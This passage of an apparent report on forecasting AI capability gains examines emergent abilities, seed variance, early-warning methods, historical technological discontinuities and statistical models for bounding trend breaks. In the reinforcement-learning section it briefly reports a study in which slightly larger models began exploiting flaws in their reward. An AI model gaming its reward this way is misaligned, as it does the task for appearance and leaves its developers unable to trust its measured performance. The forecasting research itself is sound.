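Partial credit doesn't remove every jump, either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer began to rise at the same point in training as their accuracy. By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the sudden gains of Google's LaMDA models on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a continuous score. They claimed only that some of the reported cases were products of the scoring, not that real emergence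 is impossible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Two outcomes from the same training method

Researchers usually train one model of each size, which can hide another source of jumps, the random seed. This number determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits.

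At many model sizes the scores fell into two clusters, one for runs that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one for runs that had not. As size increased, the scores rose steadily with one seed and jumped with another. The most common score also jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. Some runs succeeded once the models had three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

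The runs also fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the correct token, on the worst-predicted token in each answer. Loss changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain the clusters.

To see how this affects a forecast, suppose a run scores 5% if it fails to learn a skill and 90% if it succeeds, and that larger models succeed more often.

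| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average of many runs | One run at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The last column shows only one possible history, but the first two runs would both fail 63% of the time. A forecaster who had two scores of 5% would see no variation, even though the next run had a 60% chance of scoring 85 points higher.

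Training more models doesn't fix this if the forecaster summarises their scores with a mean and a standard deviation. At the second size, the mean is 30.5% and the standard deviation is 39 points, but no run scores near 30.5%, and two standard deviations above the mean is an impossible 108%. Zhao and colleagues recommend separately estimating the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

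Training a large model hundreds of times would be far too expensive. Instead, the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, reset the weights of its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture of data.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. A model three times the size consistently reached that range when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the data.

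These runs shared most of their initial parameters, so they don't show how much complete training runs of a frontier model would vary. But they do show that sudden gains can occur without a change in the training method. A bound based on one model per size can therefore fail even if the premise that the next model comes from the same process is true.

### Does a task's last gain predict its next one?

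The 2022 post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tested whether tasks that had just improved quickly would keep improving quickly. It compared gains between successive sizes of DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM, and between Gopher and the later Chinchilla. The correlation between one gain and the next was close to zero in every case. For PaLM, the gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the gains from 62 to 540 billion.

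Readers objected that single-task scores are very noisy. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The author replied that noise alone should make the correlation negative, because a lucky score for the middle model makes the first gain look larger and the second smaller.

Both points are correct, and a simple model shows how they fit together. Suppose each task has its own true gain, the same at both steps. Let τ be the standard deviation of these gains across tasks and σ the standard error of each score. Then

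correlation = (τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

With only noise, the correlation is −0.5. If τ and σ are both 5 points, it is zero, even though some tasks do improve faster than others. If τ is 15 points and σ is still 5, it is 0.73, so noise of this size could not hide large, lasting differences between tasks.

The author thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time. But the comparisons were not independent, since Gopher appeared in several of them, and one commenter pointed out that adding tasks doesn't add models. Some of the smaller models were also close to guessing on MMLU, so the differences between their scores contained little information. The analysis still gives a forecaster good reason not to bound a capability's next gain by its last one, but it doesn't show that progress is impossible to predict.

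An index of many tasks can be much steadier. Suppose it averages 100 tasks, each with a 10% chance of jumping by 85 points in the next model. If the jumps are independent, the index should rise by 8.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. If all 100 tasks depend on the same missing skill, the index will either stay flat or rise by 85 points. Handling the multiple-choice format in the Qwen experiment is such a skill, because every subject in MMLU depends on it.

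### Looking for progress before the score moves

If ability grows gradually while the score stays flat, a better measurement might reveal the growth early. Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved in small models whose accuracy hadn't moved. This showed that the models were learning something, but it didn't show at what size their accuracy would rise sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short proof that a score can jump when a smoothly changing quantity crosses a threshold. Forecasting the jump requires knowing the threshold and how fast the quantity is rising.

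*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method for estimating very small success rates directly. A model answers the same question repeatedly, up to 100,000 times, until it gets one or two answers right. Dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the success rate.

Researchers trained two series of models on different data, fitted curves to the results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and used them to predict the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model.

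| Task | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% too high |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% too high |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% too high |

These predictions used a separate curve for each question. With one curve for the whole test, the errors were between 9% and 21%, although the Emoji Movie prediction was better. The predictions also covered only a small increase in scale. The larger model had 1.6 times as many parameters and, since training data grew in proportion, used about 2.6 times the compute.

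The method worked less well on eight tasks that asked models to learn unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, performance improved faster and faster compared with the expected curve. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues proved that multi-step reasoning can't explain this acceleration. If all the steps are equally hard, the whole task follows the expected curve, and if some are harder, those steps slow progress. They suggested that a model contains several ways of solving a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. Curves based on this idea fit the data more closely, but Hu and colleagues called their test of it superficial. They also fitted the curves to these tasks only after the results were known.

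### Fine-tuning as an early warning

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents another way to detect hidden ability. Fine-tuning, or extra training on examples of a task, lets weaker models do better than guessing, and more examples let even weaker models do so. Snell and colleagues measured how the point at which models start to do better than guessing shifted with the number of examples, then extrapolated to the handful that a user would put in a prompt.

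They tracked capability by loss on ordinary training text, which falls as a model improves. For each number of examples D, they estimated the loss E at which performance starts to rise, using

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. The researchers based their predictions solely on partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted and true starting points differed by no more than 0.1 units of loss, the researchers' standard for success.

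To test how early the method could work, the researchers removed the most advanced versions from the data. If training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, as it has for frontier models since 2010, the results correspond to the following warning times.

| Task | Compute lead | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 10 to 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 9 to 12 months |
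| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3 times | 6 to 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 4 to 6 months |

An evaluator who needs a bound for six months could use that much notice. But these are the earliest successes in a retrospective test, and on GSM8K a failed prediction fell between two successful ones. The standard for success is also looser than it seems, because a small improvement in loss can require a much larger model. Snell and colleagues estimate that improving the loss of Meta's LLaMA 2 models by 0.15 units would require 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Loss usually falls faster with compute in smaller models, so 0.1 units probably meant a smaller difference in scale in their tests.

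The LLaMA 2 estimate came from a forecast for APPS, a programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that performance would start to rise at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't test the prediction because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

Forecasters can predict much further ahead once a model has begun to improve on a task. Snell and colleagues mention that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's task performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They warn that their own method may not work for models trained in a substantially different way, so it may miss the kind of trend break that most worries forecasters.

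### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes detect an ability in a model's internal workings before it shows up in the model's test score. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network learning addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got those pairs right but did badly on the rest until around 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

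Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network did the sums. It represented each number as a rotation around a circle, at five main frequencies, and combined the rotations. Removing those frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it.

They then went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did using only these frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. Both measures changed smoothly before test accuracy rose. The network had first memorised its examples, then gradually built the general method, and test accuracy rose only as the memorised answers were disappearing.

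Such a measure would give excellent early warning if it could be built in advance. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) proposes measures of how neurons share and combine information. These showed distinct phases before grokking and don't require knowing the mechanism, so they might give early warning.

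A model's internal workings can change abruptly during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 language models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. These components find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. At the same point in training, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next.

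### Reinforcement learning and agents

The experiments so far concern models that learn mainly by predicting text or fitting examples. Agents also learn by reinforcement and must combine many skills over a long task. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning on a single task may give less warning in such cases. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift in reasoning models trained by reinforcement, from carrying out procedures to planning strategy. Unwanted behaviour can appear suddenly too. Nanda and colleagues cite a study in which adding as little as 30% more parameters led models to start exploiting flaws in their reward.

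The ten-step task suggests how reinforcement learning could turn gradual progress into a real jump. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each task and learns only from complete successes. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time would succeed at least once on about 6% of tasks. At 65% per step it would do so on 58% of tasks, and at 80% on nearly all. A modest improvement before reinforcement learning could therefore determine whether the model has enough successes to learn from. Developers can weaken this effect by rewarding partial progress or starting with easier tasks.

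## How often technological trends have jumped

Frontier AI scores, starting with GPT-4, cover little more than three years, which is too short to show how often rare jumps occur. Other technologies have records going back decades or centuries. If AI resembles them, a forecaster can use their base rate, the share of past cases in which a jump happened.

The best-known attempt to find how often technological trends jump is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. It covers ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives, chess programs and many other trends.

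### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a trend stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention came 95 years early. AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years or more as a discontinuity and one of 100 years or more as a large discontinuity.

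How often trends have jumped depends on what the earlier trend is taken to be. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that researchers judged for themselves whether earlier progress was linear or exponential, and when the current trend began. If the data are sparse or erratic, a new point can be far from the best-guess line without being surprising, so the researchers called a discontinuity "robust" only if they thought it clearly departed from an established trend. Of the 88 discontinuities they found, 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can break several records.

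| Event | What jumped | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military payload | 351 |
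| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports at least one large robust discontinuity in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. The paper gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another, and the project's main page gives 38.

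### Nuclear weapons and a very large ship

Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from around 0.5 to around 2, or one doubling every 500 years. Nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500, another 11 doublings. At the earlier rate, that would have taken about 5,600 years, which is roughly consistent with AI Impacts' figure of 7,000. Linear growth from the same early values would have taken three million years. The size of the jump is therefore very uncertain, but it is enormous on either curve. Progress stayed fast afterwards, and *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive of 1960 at five million times the power of TNT.

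The 1945 jump in explosive power largely disappears if power is measured per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear gain on that measure, though the evidence was weak. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that during World War II, and probably for several years after it, nuclear weapons cost about as much to manufacture as conventional explosives of the same power.

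The size of the jump made by the *Great Eastern* depends more on the choice of curve than on the choice of measure. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. Measured against an exponential trend in warship size, the *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that hyperbola, Brunel's ship was only 11 or 13 years early, and the warship records themselves contain no discontinuities. The hyperbola would have predicted the following decades very badly, though, because by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

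### Paying people for examples

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching for pictures of abrupt-looking graphs, and offering rewards. AI Impacts (2015) promised $50 to $500 for a good example, and about $500 for one as good as the example of nuclear weapons. It acknowledges that these methods affected its results, and describes them as at most a loose upper bound on how often such trends jump.

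If trends with a large robust jump were five times as likely to enter the sample as trends without one, the 32% in the sample would correspond to about 9% of all trends. If they were ten times as likely, the true share would be below 5%. The real factor is unknown, and AI Impacts may also have missed some jumps because it studied certain trends for only part of their history. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by using 50 technologies that he considered roughly a random sample. His post *A prior for technological discontinuities* puts the share with big discontinuities between 8% and 24%, although "big" may not mean the same as AI Impacts' "large".

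Turning the survey into a rate for AI is harder still, because the result depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, but such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. The AI frontier has had a new record about every 33 days since o1. At 1.4% per record, the chance of such a jump within a year would be about 14%, more than a hundred times the 0.1% yearly rate.

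The bigger difficulty is that AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress and counts only those of at least ten years as discontinuities. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, ten years of progress in the time horizon is 28 doublings, or a factor of about 250 million. No single model is likely to achieve that, so the time horizon may never have a discontinuity by this definition. On the same measure, o1-preview was about a year and a half early and Claude Mythos Preview about five months early. Both jumps are far smaller than ten years, but jumps of that size matter for a six-month bound.

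The survey's two AI trends show the same problem. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012. Yet a forecaster trying to bound the next year of progress would have been badly wrong in both cases. Grace describes the chess record as so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet was also a few years ahead of trend, though that trend was very short.

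Grace's observation that sharp changes in growth rate often coincide with jumps is more useful here. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a discontinuity. When the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft broke the airspeed record in 1956, it was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record's average annual gain then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Part of this association follows from the method, since the first point on a faster trend will usually be ahead of the slower one. Grace also calls it a quick observation that needs checking. Even so, it suggests that a forecaster who sees a jump should take seriously the possibility that progress has sped up, instead of assuming that the old pace will resume.

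### Forecasting the costs of 53 technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) provides the strongest evidence for using past variation. It tests whether the past volatility of a technology's cost predicts how wrong a forecast of that cost will be, using data on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

Each forecast used only the six years of costs up to its starting point. From these, they calculated the average and volatility of the yearly change in the logarithm of cost, then projected the cost up to 20 years ahead as a random walk with drift. Using logarithms makes a 10% fall count the same at any price. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

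If the random walk is right, the average squared error should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of past yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead, and the unit is the estimated variance of one year's change. The second bracketed term is the same as in the earlier multi-step prediction interval. With five past changes, the typical error should be about 1.5 times the yearly volatility after one year, 4.5 times after five years and 14 times after twenty.

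Actual errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, so a typical error was about 1.4 times as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between neighbouring years, meaning that unusually fast progress in one year tends to continue into the next. When they added a correlation parameter of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly every horizon.

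They chose 0.63 because it matched those errors, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Estimating the parameter from the cost series gave only 0.25, and the errors were larger than that value implies. But tuning a single parameter could not have produced a match across twenty horizons, or made the pooled errors follow the predicted t-distribution.

Farmer and Lafond kept awkward periods in the data, so their forecast errors include the effects of clear trend breaks in some of the technologies. Their forecasts improved with a longer history, up to 16 years of changes, the longest they tested. If trends broke so often that old data soon became useless, a longer history should have made the forecasts worse. They also found little sign of heavy tails.

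The intervals succeed partly because they are wide. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year, with a yearly volatility of about 15%. Based on 33 years of changes, the correlated model gives a 95% interval for next year's price of 67% to 123% of the current price. For the price in ten years, the interval is 9% to 158%. This width reflects the uncertainty, but the interval includes both a collapse in price and a substantial rise.

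Applying this to AI calls for caution. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The omission matters less for an upper bound, because it mostly removes cases of disappointing progress. A more relevant weakness is that errors one year ahead were larger than predicted, and chance could only just explain the difference. In their simulations, heavy tails increased errors mainly at short horizons, so the method may be least reliable for the next step.

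Technologies that improved faster also had more volatile costs. DNA sequencing improved fastest, and the noise in its yearly change was about as large as the change itself. This counts against assuming that a field improving as fast as AI will be unusually steady.

Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles, so cost can be forecast from production instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when forecasts based on the date were wrong, forecasts based on production were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. If AI behaves the same way, a forecast based on training compute may not provide an independent check on one based on dates.

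The June 2026 forecaster could still learn from the size of the errors. A random walk gave an upper limit of about 179 on the ECI after four more records. Doubling the squared errors, as the cost data suggest, raises that limit to about 182. Including this modest correction would have been prudent.

### Speedruns and machine-learning records

Costs are yearly averages, while the AI frontier is a series of records. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied records directly in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. They started with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible, because it has far more records than any AI benchmark. Across 1,731 records in 25 categories, each new record was, on average, a smaller improvement than the one before.

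They then applied a similar model to 1,552 improvements in the best scores on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021:

log(gain) = α + β × log t + ε

The gain is measured in log-odds of the error rate, and t is 1 for a benchmark's first improvement, 2 for its second, and so on. α allows some benchmarks to have larger gains than others, and ε is normally distributed noise. The estimate of β was −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter as large as the first.

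Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size from the others. Their average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. That baseline is easy to beat because the score improved in every test case. A version in which gains shrink exponentially, instead of following a power law, did almost as well, with an error of 10.8%, so the data don't establish the power law.

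The scatter matters more for a bound. Its standard deviation is about 1 on a natural-log scale, so roughly one improvement in 50 should be more than 7.4 times the typical size. About 2% of the forecasts did miss by that factor. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that sudden large improvements are unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

A bell curve in the logarithm of the gain makes very large gains much more likely than a bell curve in the gain itself does. The bell curve in the gain itself gave odds of about one in 5,000 for a step as large as o1-preview's, based on the four steps before it. The logarithmic curve, with Erdil and Sevilla's scatter around a typical step of 1.1 points, gives odds of about one in 16. That is probably too high, because the ECI combines many benchmarks and should vary less than any one of them.

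### What benchmarks have done since

Two of the most surprising gains since November 2021 are Minerva's on MATH, from about 7% to 50%, and o3's on FrontierMath, from 2% to about 25%. In log-odds, the gains are 2.6 and 2.8, or 12 to 13 times a typical first improvement. If we treat each as its benchmark's first improvement, the model gives odds of roughly one in 60 for Minerva and one in 70 for o3. We should expect some gains of this size among hundreds of benchmarks, so these two fit the conclusion that large improvements are rare but possible.

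The model's assumption that surprises on different benchmarks are independent has held up less well. In 2024, reasoning models improved scores on many mathematics and coding benchmarks within a few months, so the large gains coincided. Erdil and Sevilla had noticed that progress in a few speedruns suddenly went from slow to fast, but they had too few examples to model these trend breaks.

Diminishing returns on each benchmark have not slowed the frontier either. Erdil and Sevilla saw no sign in 2021 that benchmarks were nearing a floor of unavoidable errors, and they expected the pattern to change when benchmarks did. MMLU has since reached such a floor. Developers moved on to harder tests, where the count of improvements starts again at one.

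### Is AI like these technologies?

The main reason to expect smooth progress is that many small contributions average out. Suppose a year's progress consists of 100 independent improvements, each worth 0.1 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected total is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1. Better data, faster chips and improved training methods all contribute to a new model, and a broad index also averages its performance over many tasks. AI Impacts' results give this some support. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities on average, while the other trends had 0.7.

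A sudden increase in spending is also less likely to produce a decade of progress at once in AI. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* asks whether the spending caused the jump, or whether governments spent so much because physicists could already see a jump ahead. AI spending is not starting from a similarly low level. Training compute for frontier models has grown at least fourfold a year, so ten years' growth would be a factor of about a million, which no company could buy at once. But a company that had been holding back could well afford one year's growth, a factor of four.

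The averaging argument also depends on the contributions being small. If one large training run supplies half of the 10 points and is proportionally as uncertain as the small contributions, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 5. Frontier AI is closer to this case than most of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, because a handful of companies train the leading models and each does only a few very large runs. Individual decisions can then dominate a trend. Grace found little explanation for the *Great Eastern* beyond Brunel's belief that it was a good idea. The German army's Paris Gun reached a record altitude partly because its builders accepted poor accuracy and a small shell in exchange for range.

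Gradual progress can also produce a jump when a technology becomes good enough to replace another. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919, two pilots made the crossing about four times as fast as the best liners. An AI agent that gradually becomes more reliable could similarly produce a jump in any measure that counts only finished projects.

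Unlike most technologies, AI can help develop its successors. Computer chips are the nearest precedent in the cost data, since engineers use computers to design them. Transistor costs fell quickly for decades, but the decline did not keep accelerating, and people still made most of the important decisions. METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests a much stronger feedback. If that feedback continues, AI progress could follow a curve more like that of the Royal Navy's warships, and bounds based on exponential growth would fail repeatedly even if no single model made a jump.

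## Ways to forecast or allow for a break

A forecaster who thinks the trend might break can build that possibility into the bound. The simplest tool is a mixture model, which combines one forecast for an unbroken trend with another for a break, weighting each by the probability of that scenario.

1. If the trend holds, the frontier gains 7 ECI points on average over the next six months, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 97.5% bound is then 7 + 1.96 × 1.5, or about 9.9 points.
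2. There is a 20% chance of a break, which adds an extra gain. The extra gain follows an exponential distribution with an average of 5 points, so small extras are common and about one break in seven adds more than 10.
3. The new bound is the gain that the frontier has a 2.5% chance of exceeding once both possibilities count. It comes to about 17.6 points.

For break chances of 10% or more, a short formula gives almost the same answer:

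bound ≈ μ + σ²/(2m) + m × ln(p / 0.025)

Here μ and σ are the on-trend average and standard deviation, p is the chance of a break and m is the average extra gain.

| Chance of a break | Bound if breaks add 5 points on average | Bound if they add 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| 20% | 17.6 | 27.9 |

Once the forecast allows for a break, the bound depends mostly on the break's chance and size. Doubling the scatter from 1.5 to 3 points would raise the bound from 9.9 to 12.9 if no break is allowed for, but only from 17.6 to 18.3 with a 20% chance of one. Past scores are best for estimating the scatter, which gives no information about how likely or how large a break is.

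The past provides very little evidence about breaks. Epoch's public frontier has had one clear break in the seven half-years since GPT-4. If each half-year has the same chance of a break, a 95% interval for that chance runs from 0.4% to 58%. Even if we knew that a break adds 5 points on average, the bound on the next jump could be from 10 to 23 points. Base rates from other technologies don't narrow these ranges much, because they depend on how one defines a jump.

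### Models in which the rate can change

A regime-switching model assumes that progress moves between a few states, each with its own rate. Economists use such models for recessions and expansions. Suppose the AI frontier gains an average of 3 points per half-year in a slow state and 7 in a fast one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both. The two averages are roughly the two rates on Epoch's index.

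A forecaster starts out 90% sure that the frontier is in the slow state. The frontier then gains 6 points in half a year, which is about six times as likely in the fast state, so the probability of the fast state rises from 10% to 40%. If the frontier gains 7 points in the next half-year, that probability rises to 96%, allowing for a 10% chance of switching states in between. The forecast for the following period weights the two states by their probabilities.

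The method suits processes that return repeatedly to the same states. Economies go in and out of recession many times, but the AI frontier has changed state only once. A model fitted in the summer of 2024 would have had no fast state to switch to, because nobody had seen one yet. A model fitted today would include rates of 6 and 14 points a year, but nothing faster.

Change-point models don't need old states to return. In each period there is some chance h that the current rate ends, and the next rate then comes from a wide distribution that the forecaster chose beforehand:

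forecast = (1 − h) × (forecast from data since the last change) + h × (forecast from the wide distribution)

A change-point model uses the same mixture, and the forecaster still has to supply h and the wide distribution. After a break, though, it can forecast from the new rate. Suppose the frontier gains 3 points in each of eight half-years and then 7 in each of the next two. The average gain over the whole record is 3.8 points, but a change-point model that has detected the change forecasts close to 7. Detection isn't immediate, because an acceleration takes months to show in benchmark data, and methods that react faster also raise more false alarms.

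### Forecasting from causes

Another approach is to forecast what drives the scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which "effective" compute grows ninefold in a year because training compute triples and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as productive.

Suppose that this ninefold growth produces 14 ECI points a year, and that equal multiples of effective compute bring equal gains. Tripling effective compute then adds 7 points. If a company plans to train its next model with three times as much compute as the trend implies, the forecaster can add 7 points to the forecast before the model exists, an adjustment that could not have been derived from past scores.

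The same arithmetic applies to AI's share of research. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and nothing else changed, algorithms would become nine times as efficient each year instead of three times. Effective compute would grow 27-fold a year, and scores would rise 1.5 times as fast. To double the overall rate, AI would have to make algorithmic progress three times as fast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, gives reasons for caution about forecasts of this kind. (Language models did most of the drafting, and RAND researchers directed them and checked the facts.) It describes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimates when AI developers will have enough compute to match the human brain by various measures. Cotra's median date for advanced AI was around 2050, while later analyses that used newer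 trend data in such models gave about 2030. Modest changes to the assumptions about biological efficiency can move the date by decades, and no independent team has systematically replicated the model or tested where it fails.

A six-month forecast should be less fragile, because companies will already have planned the training runs it depends on. It could still fail if compute improves capability more or less than expected, or if new methods arrive. The RAND review rates compute trends as a highly robust signal, but rates the continuation of scaling laws, which link compute to performance, as only a medium one. It also says that algorithmic improvements are hard to forecast, especially when companies keep them secret. A forecast built from causes can also omit one of them. Ge and colleagues included a term for base models and a term for reasoning, but none for any method that might come next.

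More automation also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. If the easy improvements have run out, AI may have to do a growing share of the research just to keep progress at the same pace.

### Information from developers

Developers know about planned compute, new training methods and unreleased models long before outsiders do. When METR published its six-month bound in November 2025, it hoped that future assessments could use developers' plans to catch trend breaks early. For the November assessment, it relied on assurances from OpenAI, backed by some confidential details, and did not verify them independently. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

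How much such an assurance should lower the bound depends on how often a developer would give it even with a break on the way. This example uses the mixture model's 20% chance of a break and assumes that a developer with no break coming would give the assurance 95% of the time.

| How often a developer with a break coming is still reassuring | Chance of a break after the assurance | Bound |
|---|---|---|
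| 30% | 7% | 12.6 |
| 70% | 16% | 16.4 |

These rates are invented, and nobody has a record from which to estimate the real ones. Even an honest developer can get this wrong, because it may not know how capable a model is until it has trained and tested it. Evaluators can improve the odds by asking for evidence instead of assurances, such as the scores of unreleased models or the size of the next training run. METR's access to Anthropic in 2026 gave it evidence of this kind, including the internal models that made the acceleration much clearer.

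The RAND review describes sharing such data as a collective-action problem. A laboratory that shares alone might help its competitors or attract regulators, so each has a reason to wait for the others. RAND suggests voluntary industry commitments, agreements arranged by governments, or a trusted consortium that would hold the data. It also recommends that laboratories measure AI's contribution to their research in a standard format. Without one, a reviewer can't tell whether two companies mean the same thing when they say AI did "half of our research".

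### Questions conditional on a breakthrough

Experts can supply the inputs that scores don't. A panel that is simply asked for the next model's score has to combine the chance of a break and its effect in a single number. It is more informative to ask separately:

1. What is the chance that a developer will introduce a major new training method within six months?
2. If that happens, how much will the frontier gain?
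3. If it doesn't, how much will the frontier gain?

The answers can be used directly in the mixture model and checked for contradictions. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance of a breakthrough and a 25% chance that a breakthrough would push the gain past 14 points. These imply at least a 5% chance of passing 14 points. If the same expert puts that chance at 1% when asked directly, at least one of the three answers has to change.

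The questions need a definition of "breakthrough" that doesn't refer to the score. If a breakthrough means an unusually large gain, the definition already contains part of the answer to the second question. A definition based on the training method avoids this, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a breakthrough occurred.

When experts disagree about the chance of a break and the evaluator gives them equal weight, it is better to average their probabilities and compute one bound than to average their separate bounds. If half the experts put the chance at 5% and half at 35%, their separate bounds are 11.2 and 20.4 points, which average 15.8, while the average probability of 20% gives a bound of 17.6. The lower bound of 15.8 would have a 3.6% chance of failing instead of 2.5%.

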